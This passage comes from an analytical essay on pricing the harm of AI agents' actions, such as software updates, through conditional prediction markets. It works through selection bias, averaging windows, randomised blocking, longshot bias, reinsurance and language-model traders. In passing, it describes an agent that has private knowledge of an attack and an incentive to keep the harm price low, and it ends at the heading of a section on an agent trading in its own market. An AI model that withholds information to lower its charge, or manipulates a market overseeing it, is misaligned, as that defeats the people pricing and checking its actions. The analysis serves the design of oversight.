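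This is strong evidence that ordinary traders will account for the voiding of bets in their prices, even without training in causal inference. It is weaker evidence against acting on the closing price, because Dynomight accepted that by the close, once the secret was out, the prices reflected what each coin would do. The early prices were misleading, but nobody had to act on them.

So Dynomight described a version in which the distortion lasts until the end. Each day, someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market at once, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to end before the secret comes out as after it. Let U be the price of coin B, and suppose that B has the higher price as long as its nature is unknown. A buyer breaks even when

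½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

The left-hand term covers an early end, when coin B is flipped with a 59% chance of heads. The other term covers an early reveal, when the buyer wins for certain if B always lands heads and otherwise gets a refund. The solution is U ≈ 0.74, well above coin A's price of 60 cents, so if the market ends early, it selects the worse coin at a price 15 cents too high.

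Hanson worked through both versions and agreed that the prices are greatly biased and that basing a decision on them would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and somebody then makes a decision that depends on that information. His advice is to avoid this sequence. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organisers can run a separate market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option alongside coin A and coin B, so that no new information comes out between the price and the choice.

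The article in Manifold's newsletter supports Hanson's view and compares the two coins to gerrymandering, a real danger that a careful designer can avoid. It says the experiment needed exact odds, a reveal before the market closed, and a market that determined its own outcome. A harm market would often come close to meeting the last two conditions, because an audit report could easily arrive during trading and the price helps determine whether the agent acts. Exact odds are not really necessary, because traders only have to expect that bad news would void their bets.

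Hanson's defence is convincing for an organisation that always bases its decisions on the market prices. A harm charge is different because the agent makes the final decision. In the security example, the agent knows about the attack before trading opens and uses that knowledge after trading closes. Traders never get the information, so the charge would still be $44,500 even if the sponsor required a decision within one second of the close.

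A related difficulty came up in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Suppose a market is meant to advise Tesla's board on whether to fire Elon Musk, but an enemy might take over the company, fire him and then wreck it. Traders would give Tesla a lower value conditional on Musk's firing, even if replacing him would help. Hanson answered that the market should be conditioned on the board approving the firing, which the board controls. His critic replied that the enemy might replace the board too. Similarly, if the library's maintainers can push the same code in an emergency, the library contract should count only a push by the agent at the agreed hour.

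### When the market creates its own bias

By January 2026, critics had also objected that the bias can arise inside the market even if the market makes the decision. Suppose a futarchy must decide whether to spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square, which would be a slight waste of money. Traders may believe that a market would approve the statue only if the economy were strong. They then expect approval to coincide with prosperity, pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and so get the statue built. A trader who bets on the statue's true effect loses money, because the contracts settle on how the country does, not on how much the statue contributed. Traders who reasoned the same way would cause a useful bailout to be rejected, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

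In the critics' model, the difference between the two conditional prices is the policy's own effect plus a term for what its approval signals about the economy. The signal matters most when traders are unsure about the economy, which is also when a market's forecast would be most useful.

The model's weak point is that it assumes a link between approval and the state of the economy instead of deriving it from how people trade. If the closing price alone settles the decision, anyone who can see that price learns nothing more from the decision, so a trader in the last minute has no reason to treat approval as news. The objection to conditional prices is much stronger earlier in trading, and it also applies if many people submit final orders without seeing one another's. In both cases, the decision will reflect information that a trader does not have when she sets her price.

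### Why the right order is not enough

A different answer to Dynomight is that the best action may still have the highest price even when prices are distorted. The commenter So8res argues that a trader can treat a high price as evidence only if other people's discoveries raised it. Suppose a coin will be flipped if its price reaches 50 cents, and five minutes before the close a trader mistakenly pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents. She caused the high price, so it doesn't show her that the coin is good, and she should sell. Traders therefore shouldn't push an action into first place unless they believe it is good, and the distorted prices will mostly be on actions that are unlikely to happen.

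This is persuasive when everyone knows that the close is five minutes away. It fails when the end could come at any time. In the version with daily draws, replace the trick coin with one that has only a 45% chance of always landing heads. The same calculation gives a price of

0.45 / (½ + ½ × 0.45) ≈ 0.62

which is still above coin A's 60 cents. If the market ends before the secret comes out, it flips a coin with a 45% chance of heads and rejects one with a 60% chance. A trader who pushes the worse coin into first place still expects to profit, because the chance of an early reveal makes up for the chance of an early end.

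To set a harm charge, a market must estimate the size of the harm accurately as well as rank the options correctly. Suppose an update adds a 1% risk of an outage, but the market price implies 4%. At either figure, the update is riskier than the default, so a sponsor that only wanted the safer option would choose the default. But the charge would be $40,000 instead of $10,000, and the agent would not release an update worth $30,000 to it, because it weighs the charge against its private benefit, which the market does not price.

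So8res also grants that prices for unlikely actions may be inaccurate. This is a serious problem here because the charge subtracts the default price, and the default is the unlikely action whenever the agent looks almost certain to act.

Hanson's evidence that the problem is rare has the same limitation. His post *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, considers a board choosing whether to keep a chief executive. Traders know only that the two possible share values, one if the executive stays and one if the executive goes, form a point somewhere inside an oval. The board knows the exact point and takes the better option. Traders therefore price "keep" by averaging over the part of the oval where keeping is better, and price "dump" by averaging over the rest. In the worst case, these prices favour keeping the executive when averages over the whole oval would favour dumping. Hanson then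 draws ovals with many other correlations between the two values and finds that such reversals are uncommon. But the prices can differ from the values at the oval's centre without reversing the advice, and a harm charge based on them would still be wrong.

### Charging the closing price or an average

The price moves throughout the week, so a sponsor must also decide which price to use. Bailey, in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), notes that a decision market can use the price at a specific time or an average over some window. A last-minute trade can't move an average far, which makes averaging seem safer, but it can also let a dangerous update through.

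An agent can either return to an old version with no risk of an outage or release an update that is worth $50,000 to the agent. The update is equally likely to be a good version with a 1% risk of an outage or a bad one with an 8% risk. Halfway through trading, an auditor announces which it is.

Suppose the sponsor charges the closing price. The agent releases the good version for a charge of $10,000 but drops the bad one because it would cost $80,000. Traders foresee this, so before the announcement they pay only one cent for the contract, although the average risk across the two versions is 4.5%. This is Dynomight's distortion, but it doesn't affect the charge because the sponsor ignores the early price.

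Suppose the sponsor charges the average of the prices before and after the announcement. If traders expect the agent to push only the good version, the early price is one cent. The average for the bad version is then (0.01 + 0.08)/2 = 0.045, so the charge is $45,000 and the agent pushes it. But if traders expect the agent to push both versions, the early price should be 4.5 cents. The average for the bad version then rises to 6.25 cents and the charge to $62,500, and the agent drops it, so neither expectation can be right every time.

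The market settles only if the agent pushes the bad version some of the time. For that, the agent must not care whether it pushes or not, so the charge must be exactly $50,000. Let x be the early price. Then

(x + 0.08)/2 = 0.05, so x = 0.02

Let π be the chance that the agent pushes a bad version. The agent always pushes a good one, so the early price is the average risk among updates that go out:

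(0.01 + 0.08π)/(1 + π) = 0.02

0.01 + 0.08π = 0.02 + 0.02π

π = 1/6

The bad version gets through one time in six. If the agent pushed it less often, the early price would fall and pushing would become profitable, and if it pushed more often, the early price would rise and pushing would become unprofitable. In practice the agent need not choose at random, because small differences in what each update is worth to it would have the same effect.

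| Price that sets the charge | Charge for the good version | Charge for the bad version | Chance that a bad version goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $45,000 | $45,000 | 100% |
| Average of before and after | $15,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Closing price | $10,000 | $80,000 | 0 |

An audit of the sponsor's books would not reveal the problem, because the totals match. A sponsor that charges the average expects to collect $11,667 per proposal, and the updates that go out cause $11,667 of expected harm per proposal. The sponsor charges $5,000 too much for each good version and $30,000 too little for each bad one that goes out, and these errors cancel in expectation.

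How much averaging is tolerable depends on when the news arrives. If a share w of the averaging window comes before the news, the lowest possible charge for the bad version is $1 million × (0.01w + 0.08(1 − w)), which is above $50,000 when w is less than 3/7. But if the news arrives three-quarters of the way through the window, the bad version goes out three times in four, by the same reasoning as before.

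The closing price, however, leaves no time to correct the kind of costless false alarm described earlier. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a compromise in which the organisers measure prices over a short period announced in advance, and pay more for information just before it begins so that news comes out early. For the library, that might mean paying a bonus for trades on Wednesday and averaging the price over the last hour on Thursday. The hour gives other traders time to undo a false alarm, and the bonus makes real news less likely to arrive during it.

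### Removing the agent's private information

Deciding promptly deals with news that reaches everyone, but not with the attack that only the agent can see. For that, the sponsor has to get what the agent knows into the prices or stop it from influencing the action. The table shows several methods applied to the security fix. Negative figures are payments to the agent.

| Method | Resulting charge |
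|---|---|
| Decide immediately after closing | $44,500 |
| Reveal whether there is an attack, through publication or insider trading | −$20,000 under attack, −$5,000 otherwise |
| Run separate markets for attack and no attack | −$8,000 |
| Block 5% of pushes at random, and settle the default market whenever the update stays back | $43,500 |
| Block 5% of pushes at random, and settle the default market only on those blocks | −$15,400 |

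The simplest remedy is for the sponsor to require the agent to publish its traffic logs with its code. Traders then know whether there is an attack, and they price both contracts for the same situation. They also learn something from the fact that the agent filed at all, but this affects both contracts equally because the filing comes before trading. However, a log can be incomplete, and the sponsor may not notice what the agent left out. Publishing the logs could also help the attackers.

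The agent could instead publish the highest charge it would pay, and the sponsor could release the update automatically if the closing charge is lower. The hidden attack might lead the agent to set a higher limit, but traders could see the limit and take it into account. The release would then depend only on public facts. But a trader who wants a dangerous update released would also know exactly where to stop buying to keep the charge below the limit.

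Hanson's longest-standing remedy is to let insiders trade. An engineer who knows about the attack can move both prices to their correct values without publishing any logs, but would earn little for doing so. If b is $10,000 and the agent still pushes 90% of the time under attack, the engineer expects to earn about $40 for raising the update price from 5.7 to 8 cents. Raising the default price from 1.2 to 10 cents is worth about $1,250, but only if the agent doesn't push, which happens 10% of the time. The engineer therefore expects about $165 in total for turning a charge of $44,500 into a credit of $20,000. The best-informed insider may also be the agent itself, which has an incentive to keep the price low.

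If nobody will disclose the hidden fact in time, the sponsor can make the contracts depend on it. Anders_H describes this as controlling for confounding, a confounder being a hidden common cause such as Kim's hold on power. The sponsor would run one pair of markets that count only if there was an attack, another pair that count only if there was not, and a fifth market on the attack itself. Weighting the prices by the chance of an attack gives the causal risks, 0.020 and 0.028. This works only if the sponsor thought of attacks beforehand and the judge can establish afterwards whether one took place. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of conditional markets, so ten such facts would require 2,048, nearly all of which would be void. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* concludes that the approach is not feasible.

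In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests an easier solution, which is to add a second set of markets that forecast what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning. Democratic policies always produce three points more growth than Republican ones, but the ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points because a Republican victory is more likely if oil is found. By election eve, everyone knows whether it has been found. Markets that forecast the election-eve prices therefore average over both possibilities at their true probabilities and recover the full three-point gap.

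For the library, such forecasts would be useful if the attack were likely to become public by Thursday. The sponsor could then quote the agent a sound estimate on Monday, although by Thursday it could use the closing prices instead. Alexander acknowledges that the method can fail when bettors still don't know, just before the vote, about a variable that affects the decision. The same problem arises with the agent's decision. These side bets would also pay out on the closing price whatever the agent did, so anyone holding enough of them would have a reason to manipulate that price.

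The remaining option is randomisation, which works even if the agent discloses nothing. A random draw can't depend on the attack, so the cases it selects are typical of the whole. The flat 5% rule that Liu and colleagues describe has this property because it selects papers regardless of their quality. Imposing updates at random has the drawbacks described earlier, and Hanson prefers to randomise only refusals. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he proposes that a futarchy reject at random about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, which he expects to produce good estimates of what happens without them.

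A reader of the post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the security example suggests that it would. If the sponsor blocks 5% of pushes at random but settles the default market whenever the update isn't released, for any reason, few of the settled cases are random blocks. The default price rises from 1.24 to 1.35 cents, and the charge falls by only about $1,000.

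Suppose instead that the default market counts only when the agent has accepted the charge and the random draw then blocks the update. Those cases have the same mix of attack and calm as the updates that go out. The default contract then trades at 7.2 cents and the update contract stays at 5.7. The difference gives the sponsor the average effect of the updates the agent wants to push, a $15,400 reduction in harm. The sponsor doesn't need to know about the attack and never has to release anything dangerous. But the default market would count for only 1.3% of proposals (5% of 26%), so traders would have to tie up money in many bets that never settle.

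## Rare harms and markets with few traders

A market that rewards honesty and measures the right causal effect can still set a bad charge if nobody finds it worthwhile to trade. A developer who discovers that the library update has a 10% risk instead of 3% expects to earn $530 if her bet counts. That reward shrinks quickly as the harm gets rarer, even when the harm is large enough to keep the charge high.

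### A $14 reward for a $900,000 correction

Suppose the library also runs in hospitals and payment systems, and an update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The old version carries no risk, b is still $10,000, and the update is worth $2 million to the agent. The contract trades at $0.0001, so the charge is $100,000. A developer then finds that the true chance is 1 in 1,000, which makes the correct charge $1 million. The agent would go ahead at either charge, so the developer's bet will count.

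She buys until the price reaches $0.001:

contracts bought = 10,000 × ln[(0.001/0.999) / (0.0001/0.9999)] ≈ 23,035

cost = 10,000 × ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ $9

expected profit = 0.001 × 23,035 − 9 ≈ $14

For $14 on average, she has corrected the charge by $900,000. In 999 cases out of 1,000 she simply loses her $9.

When probabilities are small, the expected profit is roughly

b × p × (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

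where p is the true chance and k is how many times higher it is than the market price. With k = 10, the bracket is about 1.40. The reward is therefore proportional to p, and the size of the loss does not appear in it at all. To pay the developer $5,000, the sponsor needs

b = 5,000 / 0.001403 ≈ $3.56 million

and its worst-case loss, b times the log of 1 over the opening price, becomes

3.56 million × ln(10,000) ≈ $33 million

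In each row of the next table, the true chance is ten times the opening price and the correct charge rises by $900,000.

| Opening price | Loss | Expected reward at b = $10,000 | b needed to pay $5,000 | Sponsor's worst-case loss at that b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $1,445 | $35,000 | $159,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $141 | $355,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $14 | $3.6 million | $33 million |
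| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $1.40 | $36 million | $410 million |

A large insurer could hold a $33 million reserve for a single update. The reserve is about 3% of the loss in question, and if the opening price is a sound estimate, the sponsor pays traders at most about $3,600 on average. But the insurer could not hold that much for every update that might conceivably cause a disaster.

### Why nobody corrects a price that is too high

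Now suppose the chance really is 1 in 10,000, but someone has mistakenly pushed the price up to $0.001. The charge is $1 million when it should be $100,000. To correct it, a trader buys contracts that pay $1 if there is no disaster. Each costs $0.999 and is worth $0.9999 on average, so the return over the life of the contract is

(0.9999 − 0.999) / 0.999 ≈ 0.09%

That is the return on the first contract, and it falls towards zero as the price approaches its correct value. Fully correcting the mistake, which cost only $9 to make, ties up $23,026 for 90 days and earns $6.70 on average. The same money would earn about $227 in a bank over that time, at an assumed interest rate of 4% a year.

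At that interest rate, nobody has a reason to bet against the disaster until the contract's price reaches about 0.99 cents. The charge could therefore stay at $9.9 million, nearly a hundred times too high, because no one could profit by correcting it. If the contract ran for five years, the price could reach about 17 cents.

There is some evidence that waiting has this effect. Page and Clemen, cited in *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), found that prices on InTrade, a former prediction market, were too high for unlikely outcomes when contracts had a long time to run, but showed no significant error close to settlement. They attributed this to traders discounting later payments. A harm charge has to use the early price, because the agent pays before anything has happened.

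### How accurate low prices are

People have overpaid for unlikely outcomes in many betting markets, so bets on longshots have earned lower average returns than bets on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. Two recent studies measure it on the largest prediction markets.

Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades on Polymarket. Both teams calculated what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts to the end.

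| Market and method | Average return on contracts below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, 2021 to April 2025 | a loss of more than 60% |
| Polymarket, November 2022 to March 2026, weighted by money spent | −19.3% |
| Polymarket, each contract weighted equally | −6.3% |
| Polymarket, each event weighted equally | +4.1% |

If a loss of 60% applied evenly, these contracts would have paid out about 40% as often as their prices implied, and a harm charge based on those prices would be 2.5 times as high as it should be. Kalshi's fee at the time was about 7% of the price of a cheap contract, which explains only a little of the loss. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. They also find some evidence that the bias is shrinking.

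The Polymarket result is much less clear. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3% loss on longshots runs from a 47% loss to an 8.3% gain. The loss also becomes a gain when each event is counted once, because events with many contracts, such as a presidential election with a contract for each candidate, tend to have worse returns on longshots. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency under both main methods, but not in sport. A sponsor can't expect a standard discount on low prices to work for software outages.

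Returns are also a misleading measure of the error in a harm charge. With each contract weighted equally, Polymarket longshots lost money, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe explain that a return divides the error by the price, which magnifies errors in the cheapest contracts. A harm charge multiplies the price by the loss, so its accuracy depends on the error in percentage points. An error of 0.24 points is small by most standards and would change the charge for a $1 million outage by only $2,400. For a $1 billion loss, it would change the charge by $2.4 million, 24 times the correct charge for a 1 in 10,000 risk.

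Neither study can show whether market prices distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. Kalshi's contracts traded only in whole cents from 1 to 99 during the period studied. The lowest price, 1 cent, implies a 1% risk and would set a charge of $10 million on a possible $1 billion loss. Even with finer prices, a sponsor would need about 3,000 settled contracts without a disaster to rule out a risk as high as 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

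Locked-up money does not appear to be the main cause of the longshot bias. Some Polymarket events let traders lock up less money by using the same collateral for several mutually exclusive outcomes, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot losses were no smaller there. They also found losses in markets without reported fees, though Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees produce a form of the bias on their own. In his model, a fee on winnings generally moves the price away from the true probability, whereas an equal trading fee on both sides of a contract does not. A sponsor that has to charge traders should therefore use an equal trading fee.

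Betting against overpriced longshots can also lose money. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, simulated 11,924 bets against unlikely daily temperatures in July 2026. The bets won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.13% before fees, because each loss wiped out many small gains. The data cover only one month and one kind of market, but a trader who corrects inflated disaster prices faces the same pattern of payoffs and must wait much longer for them.

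Even without this bias, a market price may not show traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by Charles Manski in which every trader stakes all their wealth on the side they prefer. A price of p is then consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². For the ordinary library contract at three cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%, which corresponds to a charge of $900 to $59,100.

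### Traders who cannot pay and winners who cannot collect

In the automated market, traders pay in full when they buy, so they can't default. Letting them put down less would tie up less of their money, but it would also make large disasters look less likely than they are.

Suppose a fund with $10 million promises to pay $100 million if a disaster happens, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. A fair price for that promise is $100,000. But the fund can lose only the $10 million it has, so its expected loss is about $10,000. It will sell the promise for anything above that, so the price could imply a risk as low as about 1 in 10,000. *Secondary Risk Markets*, an essay on insuring rare catastrophes, describes the same temptation for an insurer that knows it would be bankrupt anyway.

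Some disasters would also prevent winners from collecting or using their money. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the trader, courts and banks would be able to settle the bet in only a quarter of the scenarios where it does. The trader will then pay about a quarter of a cent for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. If the bet could not be settled in any of those scenarios, she will pay nothing, however likely the disaster is. *Secondary Risk Markets* reaches this conclusion about human extinction, since people who bet on it would never get paid. Raising b cannot help in that case because it only increases a payout that nobody could collect.

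### More actions than traders

Bürgi and colleagues' data cover 46,282 Kalshi contracts over about four years, excluding hourly markets and contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. If each action had its own market, a single agent that proposed 1,000 actions a day would need that many markets in 47 days. If each market took 90 days to settle, 90,000 could be open at once. The median Kalshi contract attracted $8,982 in stakes, and matching that in all 90,000 markets would take about $800 million.

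Opening a market also doesn't guarantee that anyone will trade in it. About one in six of the 729,133 contracts in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data had no trades.

A market with few traders can still forecast well if one of them has relevant information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real markets that used the same logarithmic rule. Informed traders were a small minority, but markets that had them forecast better than markets that did not. The bigger difficulty is getting private knowledge, such as a fault that only one developer has noticed, into the price. Galanis also cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets by Page and Siemroth, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

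### Pricing classes of actions

Car insurers don't study each journey. *Secondary Risk Markets* notes that there are enough drivers for simple prediction rules to work. A sponsor could likewise price a whole class of updates instead of pricing each one separately.

Suppose agents release 10,000 similar updates in a quarter, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%, which is much easier to trade. If a developer discovers that the whole class is ten times as dangerous as assumed, she can move the price from 63% to more than 99.9%. With b still at $10,000, she expects to earn about $4,580 instead of $14, and the sponsor's worst-case loss is only $10,000. Prices near 100% are hard to convert back into a risk per update, so a contract that paid according to the number of disasters would work better.

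The class market helps little if a trader knows about just one dangerous update. Raising one risk out of 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 barely changes the class price, and she would expect to earn about a quarter of a cent. Every agent also pays the same charge, regardless of its own update's risk. If half the updates carry no risk and the other half carry 2 in 10,000, every agent pays $100,000. When each update is worth $150,000 to its agent, the agents release them all, and every risky one causes an expected net social loss of $50,000. If an update is worth only $80,000, the charge blocks it even when it is harmless. Over time, agents with safe updates may leave the class, which would raise its average risk.

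Narrower classes reduce these errors but attract fewer trades. Agents would also look for the cheapest class that their update could plausibly belong to.

A combinatorial market keeps the individual prices and links them through what the actions have in common. Hanson designed the logarithmic rule with such markets in mind. Suppose 500 updates use the same compression routine. The routine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault, which would give each update a 10% chance of disaster. A developer who finds that the fault is ten times as likely as that can make one trade on the routine, and the market raises all 500 prices tenfold. She expects to earn $141, since she is now betting on a 1 in 100 event.

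She could have earned about $7,000 in total from 500 separate markets, but only by making 500 trades, and the sponsor would have had to fund every market. The linked market therefore mainly reduces the number of trades and the subsidies needed, and does less to raise the reward for research. It also needs a judge who can establish whether the routine was faulty, and someone to specify how the risks are connected. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations, so the software has to simplify, and it may leave out the connection that causes the disaster.

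### Betting on early signs of trouble

The sponsor can also settle contracts on something more common that tends to come before a disaster. Suppose 2% of updates need an emergency fix within a week, and one in 200 of those goes on to cause the $1 billion loss. The overall risk is again 1 in 10,000. A contract on the emergency fix trades at two cents, and the sponsor computes

charge = $1 billion × price / 200

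If the developer's discovery makes both the fix and the disaster ten times as likely, she moves the price to 20 cents. She expects to earn about $2,980 and gets paid within a week. This resembles the proxy forecasting described earlier, but the warning sign can be seen only if the update goes out, so the bet is still void if an alarm stops the update.

*Secondary Risk Markets* applies the same idea inside a project. If a disaster would cost a billion dollars and engineers can estimate how much each small failure contributes to it, they might price a small failure at $1,000. A $5,000 safety measure is then worth buying only if it prevents more than five small failures.

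The weak point is the assumption of one disaster for every 200 warning signs. If the real ratio is 1 in 20, the charge is ten times too low, and only past disasters or engineering models can reveal the mistake. The ratio may also change once money depends on it. A company that postpones its emergency fixes makes the warning sign rarer and the disaster more likely, while traders who expect the delay bid the price down. A hidden back door might give no warning sign.

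### Paying interest and opening fewer markets

The simplest fix is to pay interest on stakes. If the sponsor invests the stakes and passes on the full return, traders no longer lose $227 in interest by correcting an inflated price, and selling well below 0.99 cents becomes worthwhile. But the correction still earns only $6.70, which is too little to pay anyone to read the code. The Polymarket evidence on shared collateral also gives reason to doubt that the longshot bias would disappear.

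The sponsor could also open fewer markets and put more money into each. Instead of opening 1,000 markets a day with b at $10,000, it could pick ten proposals at random and set b at $1 million. The total reserve would stay at about $92 million, but a trader would earn about $1,400 for each tenfold correction, which might justify a few hours of work. The other 990 agents would pay a charge based on the average of the sample.

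This is a good way to learn how risky a class of actions is, but it does little to deter the unusually risky actions in that class. An agent whose proposal carried a 1 in 1,000 risk would pay $1 million if the sponsor picked it and about $100,000 otherwise, or $109,000 on average. To raise the average to the correct $1 million, the sponsor would have to charge about $90 million whenever it picked such a proposal. The agent would withdraw unless the rules committed it, before the draw, to paying. Few companies could pay that much for an update worth $2 million.

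### Reinsurance for very large risks

For a few very large risks, the sponsor could require insurance and let insurers bet against one another's estimates. *Secondary Risk Markets* explains the idea with the example of Alice, who wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will break it, and Carol thinks 9%. In an ordinary insurance market, Alice buys cover from Bob for $51, and Carol's higher estimate has no effect. The cheapest insurer may be the one who most underestimates the risk.

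In the proposed scheme, the insurer who takes on the risk posts a bond worth twice the possible damage. Half is set aside for the victim, and the other half backs bets on the accident, which other insurers can buy at a rising series of prices. Carol, another insurer, buys from Bob until the price settles near 7%. If Alice's contract follows that price, she pays $70, so she borrows the camera if the shoot is worth $80 to her but not if it is worth $60.

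For the $1 billion disaster, the scheme does reward scepticism. An insurer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, when others say 1 in 10,000, could buy $900,000 of cover between those two prices for about $495. It values that cover at $900, so it expects to gain $405, far more than $14. But the bond is $2 billion, and at 4% a year it costs almost $20 million in interest over 90 days, or about 200 times the correct charge. Even if the bond earns interest, the insurer will want to be paid for having its money at risk. A premium of 0.1% on the half set aside for victims comes to $1 million, ten times the correct charge.

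Catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, cover this cost by paying interest plus a premium on money held in escrow. They guarantee that the money is there when a disaster strikes. They are less useful for estimating expected losses, because the premium also compensates investors for bearing risk, and for very unlikely events that compensation can exceed the expected loss.

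*Secondary Risk Markets* calls its scheme "half-baked". In the discussion below the essay, its author admits that Bob could buy all the bets himself, which would turn the scheme back into ordinary insurance. To fix this, a commenter suggests requiring Bob to offer other insurers at least as much of the risk as he sells to Alice. Carol also gains if the camera breaks, which gives her a small motive to break it. For catastrophes that would leave nobody alive to settle the bets, the discussion falls back on ordinary liability, ordinary insurance and bets on short-term questions.

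### AI systems as traders

Software could reduce the reserve a sponsor needs by making research cheaper. Suppose a program can read an update for $1, and one update in 100 has a fault that makes the disaster ten times as likely. If b is $10,000, a program that always finds the fault earns an average of 14 cents per update from these discoveries. To cover the program's costs, b must be about $71,000, which makes the sponsor's worst-case loss about $656,000. That is a fiftieth of the reserve needed to pay a human $5,000.

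Galanis tested whether AI traders would produce good prices in 4,076 markets that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. In each market, three language models took turns trading over three, six or nine rounds. Each model started with £1,000 and received private answers to one or two of three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Together, the three models always had enough information to determine the contract's value. In theory, fully rational traders should have reached that value at every level of difficulty.

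The first 3,500 markets, run in January 2026, used eight models in twelve teams. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model and four were mixed. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table shows how often the final price came within ten cents of the true value.

| Difficulty | When the contract pays | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
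|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two answers are yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are yes, but one is in fact no | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes, and they are | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes, but all three are | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, each trader sees two yes answers and cannot tell whether the third answer is also yes. The first two traders should therefore leave the price at 50 cents. The third trader can work out the truth only by realising that the second would have moved the price if the answer the third cannot see were no. Galanis notes that people also struggle with reasoning more than two steps deep.

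When markets with better models failed, the price mostly ended near 50 cents instead of being almost completely wrong. In the very hard markets, the share of prices that were almost completely wrong fell from 30.3% across all the January teams to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended near 50 cents rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis calls a price near 50 cents benign for a trader but unhelpful for anyone reading it. It would be worse for a harm charge, because a price of 50 cents on a $1 billion loss would set a charge of $500 million.

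Accuracy did not improve significantly when the traders could post public comments, had more rounds, were told to plan ahead or were given descriptions of earlier markets' results. The average trader in the first set of markets lost £46, and only one of the eight models made a profit. A company would not run such traders for long, even if their forecasts were useful to a sponsor.

The hard version is probably the closest to a software disaster, which may happen only if a fault, an unusual configuration and a missing backup coincide, each known to a different party. Even in that version, every answer was equally likely to be yes or no, so the experiment doesn't show how these models price a risk of 1 in 10,000. Newer models have come out since the April tests.

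Comparisons with human forecasters are more encouraging, though they concern common events. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research in which the combined forecasts of many language models matched or approached those of human crowds. In its own experiment, people traded alongside simpler algorithms trained on the results of 402 replication studies. These mixed markets forecast 30 further replications, five in each of six fields, and generally did at least as well as algorithm-only markets, except in marketing and education. Five studies per field is a small test, and the algorithms relied on hundreds of past results, which a sponsor pricing a new kind of disaster would not have.

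Real markets set a high standard for any automated forecaster. Galanis cites work by Diercks and colleagues in which Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and growth were at least as accurate as those of professional forecasters. But many people follow inflation and growth, and the government publishes the figures on schedule. Neither is true of the effects of an obscure software update.

### Whether copies of one model add information

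A sponsor could easily attract a hundred automated traders and still get little more than one opinion. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, a hundred forecasters are worth about 1.25 independent ones, and no number of additional copies can raise that above 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, the same hundred are worth nearly five.

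Copies can also make a price much worse if they mistake one another's trades for fresh evidence. Suppose a model reads the update and sees a sign of danger that makes the disaster ten times as likely. The first copy correctly moves the price from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The second finds the same sign, assumes the first knew something else, and multiplies the odds by ten again. After five copies the price is 91 cents and the charge is about $909 million, although all five saw the same piece of evidence. A careful trader would stop at 1 in 1,000, but would have to work out what the earlier traders had seen, which is the kind of reasoning that failed in Galanis' harder markets.

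The information the copies have read matters more than the number of copies. In Galanis' same-model teams, each trader held different private information, and the copies often combined it successfully. A hundred copies reading only the library's published code will mostly repeat one another, but a hospital's copy that can see the hospital's own configuration may add something that the code does not contain.

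Mixing models should help for a similar reason, but there is little evidence for this. Galanis found that teams with a wider spread of ability made smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets, but found no significant effect on the typical market or on the average. That study measured differences in ability, but two equally able models from different companies might still have different blind spots. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites a finding by Fügener and colleagues that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but a crowd less accurate, because it reduces the variety of their judgments. Human traders who all consult the same model could lose their independence in this way.

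A sponsor could therefore ask traders to declare which model they use and what private data it can see, and limit how far traders with the same answers can together move the price. The sponsor would have trouble checking these declarations. The danger is greatest when the agent that wrote the update runs on the same model as most of the traders, because they may well overlook the same fault it did.

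## When the charged agent trades in its own market

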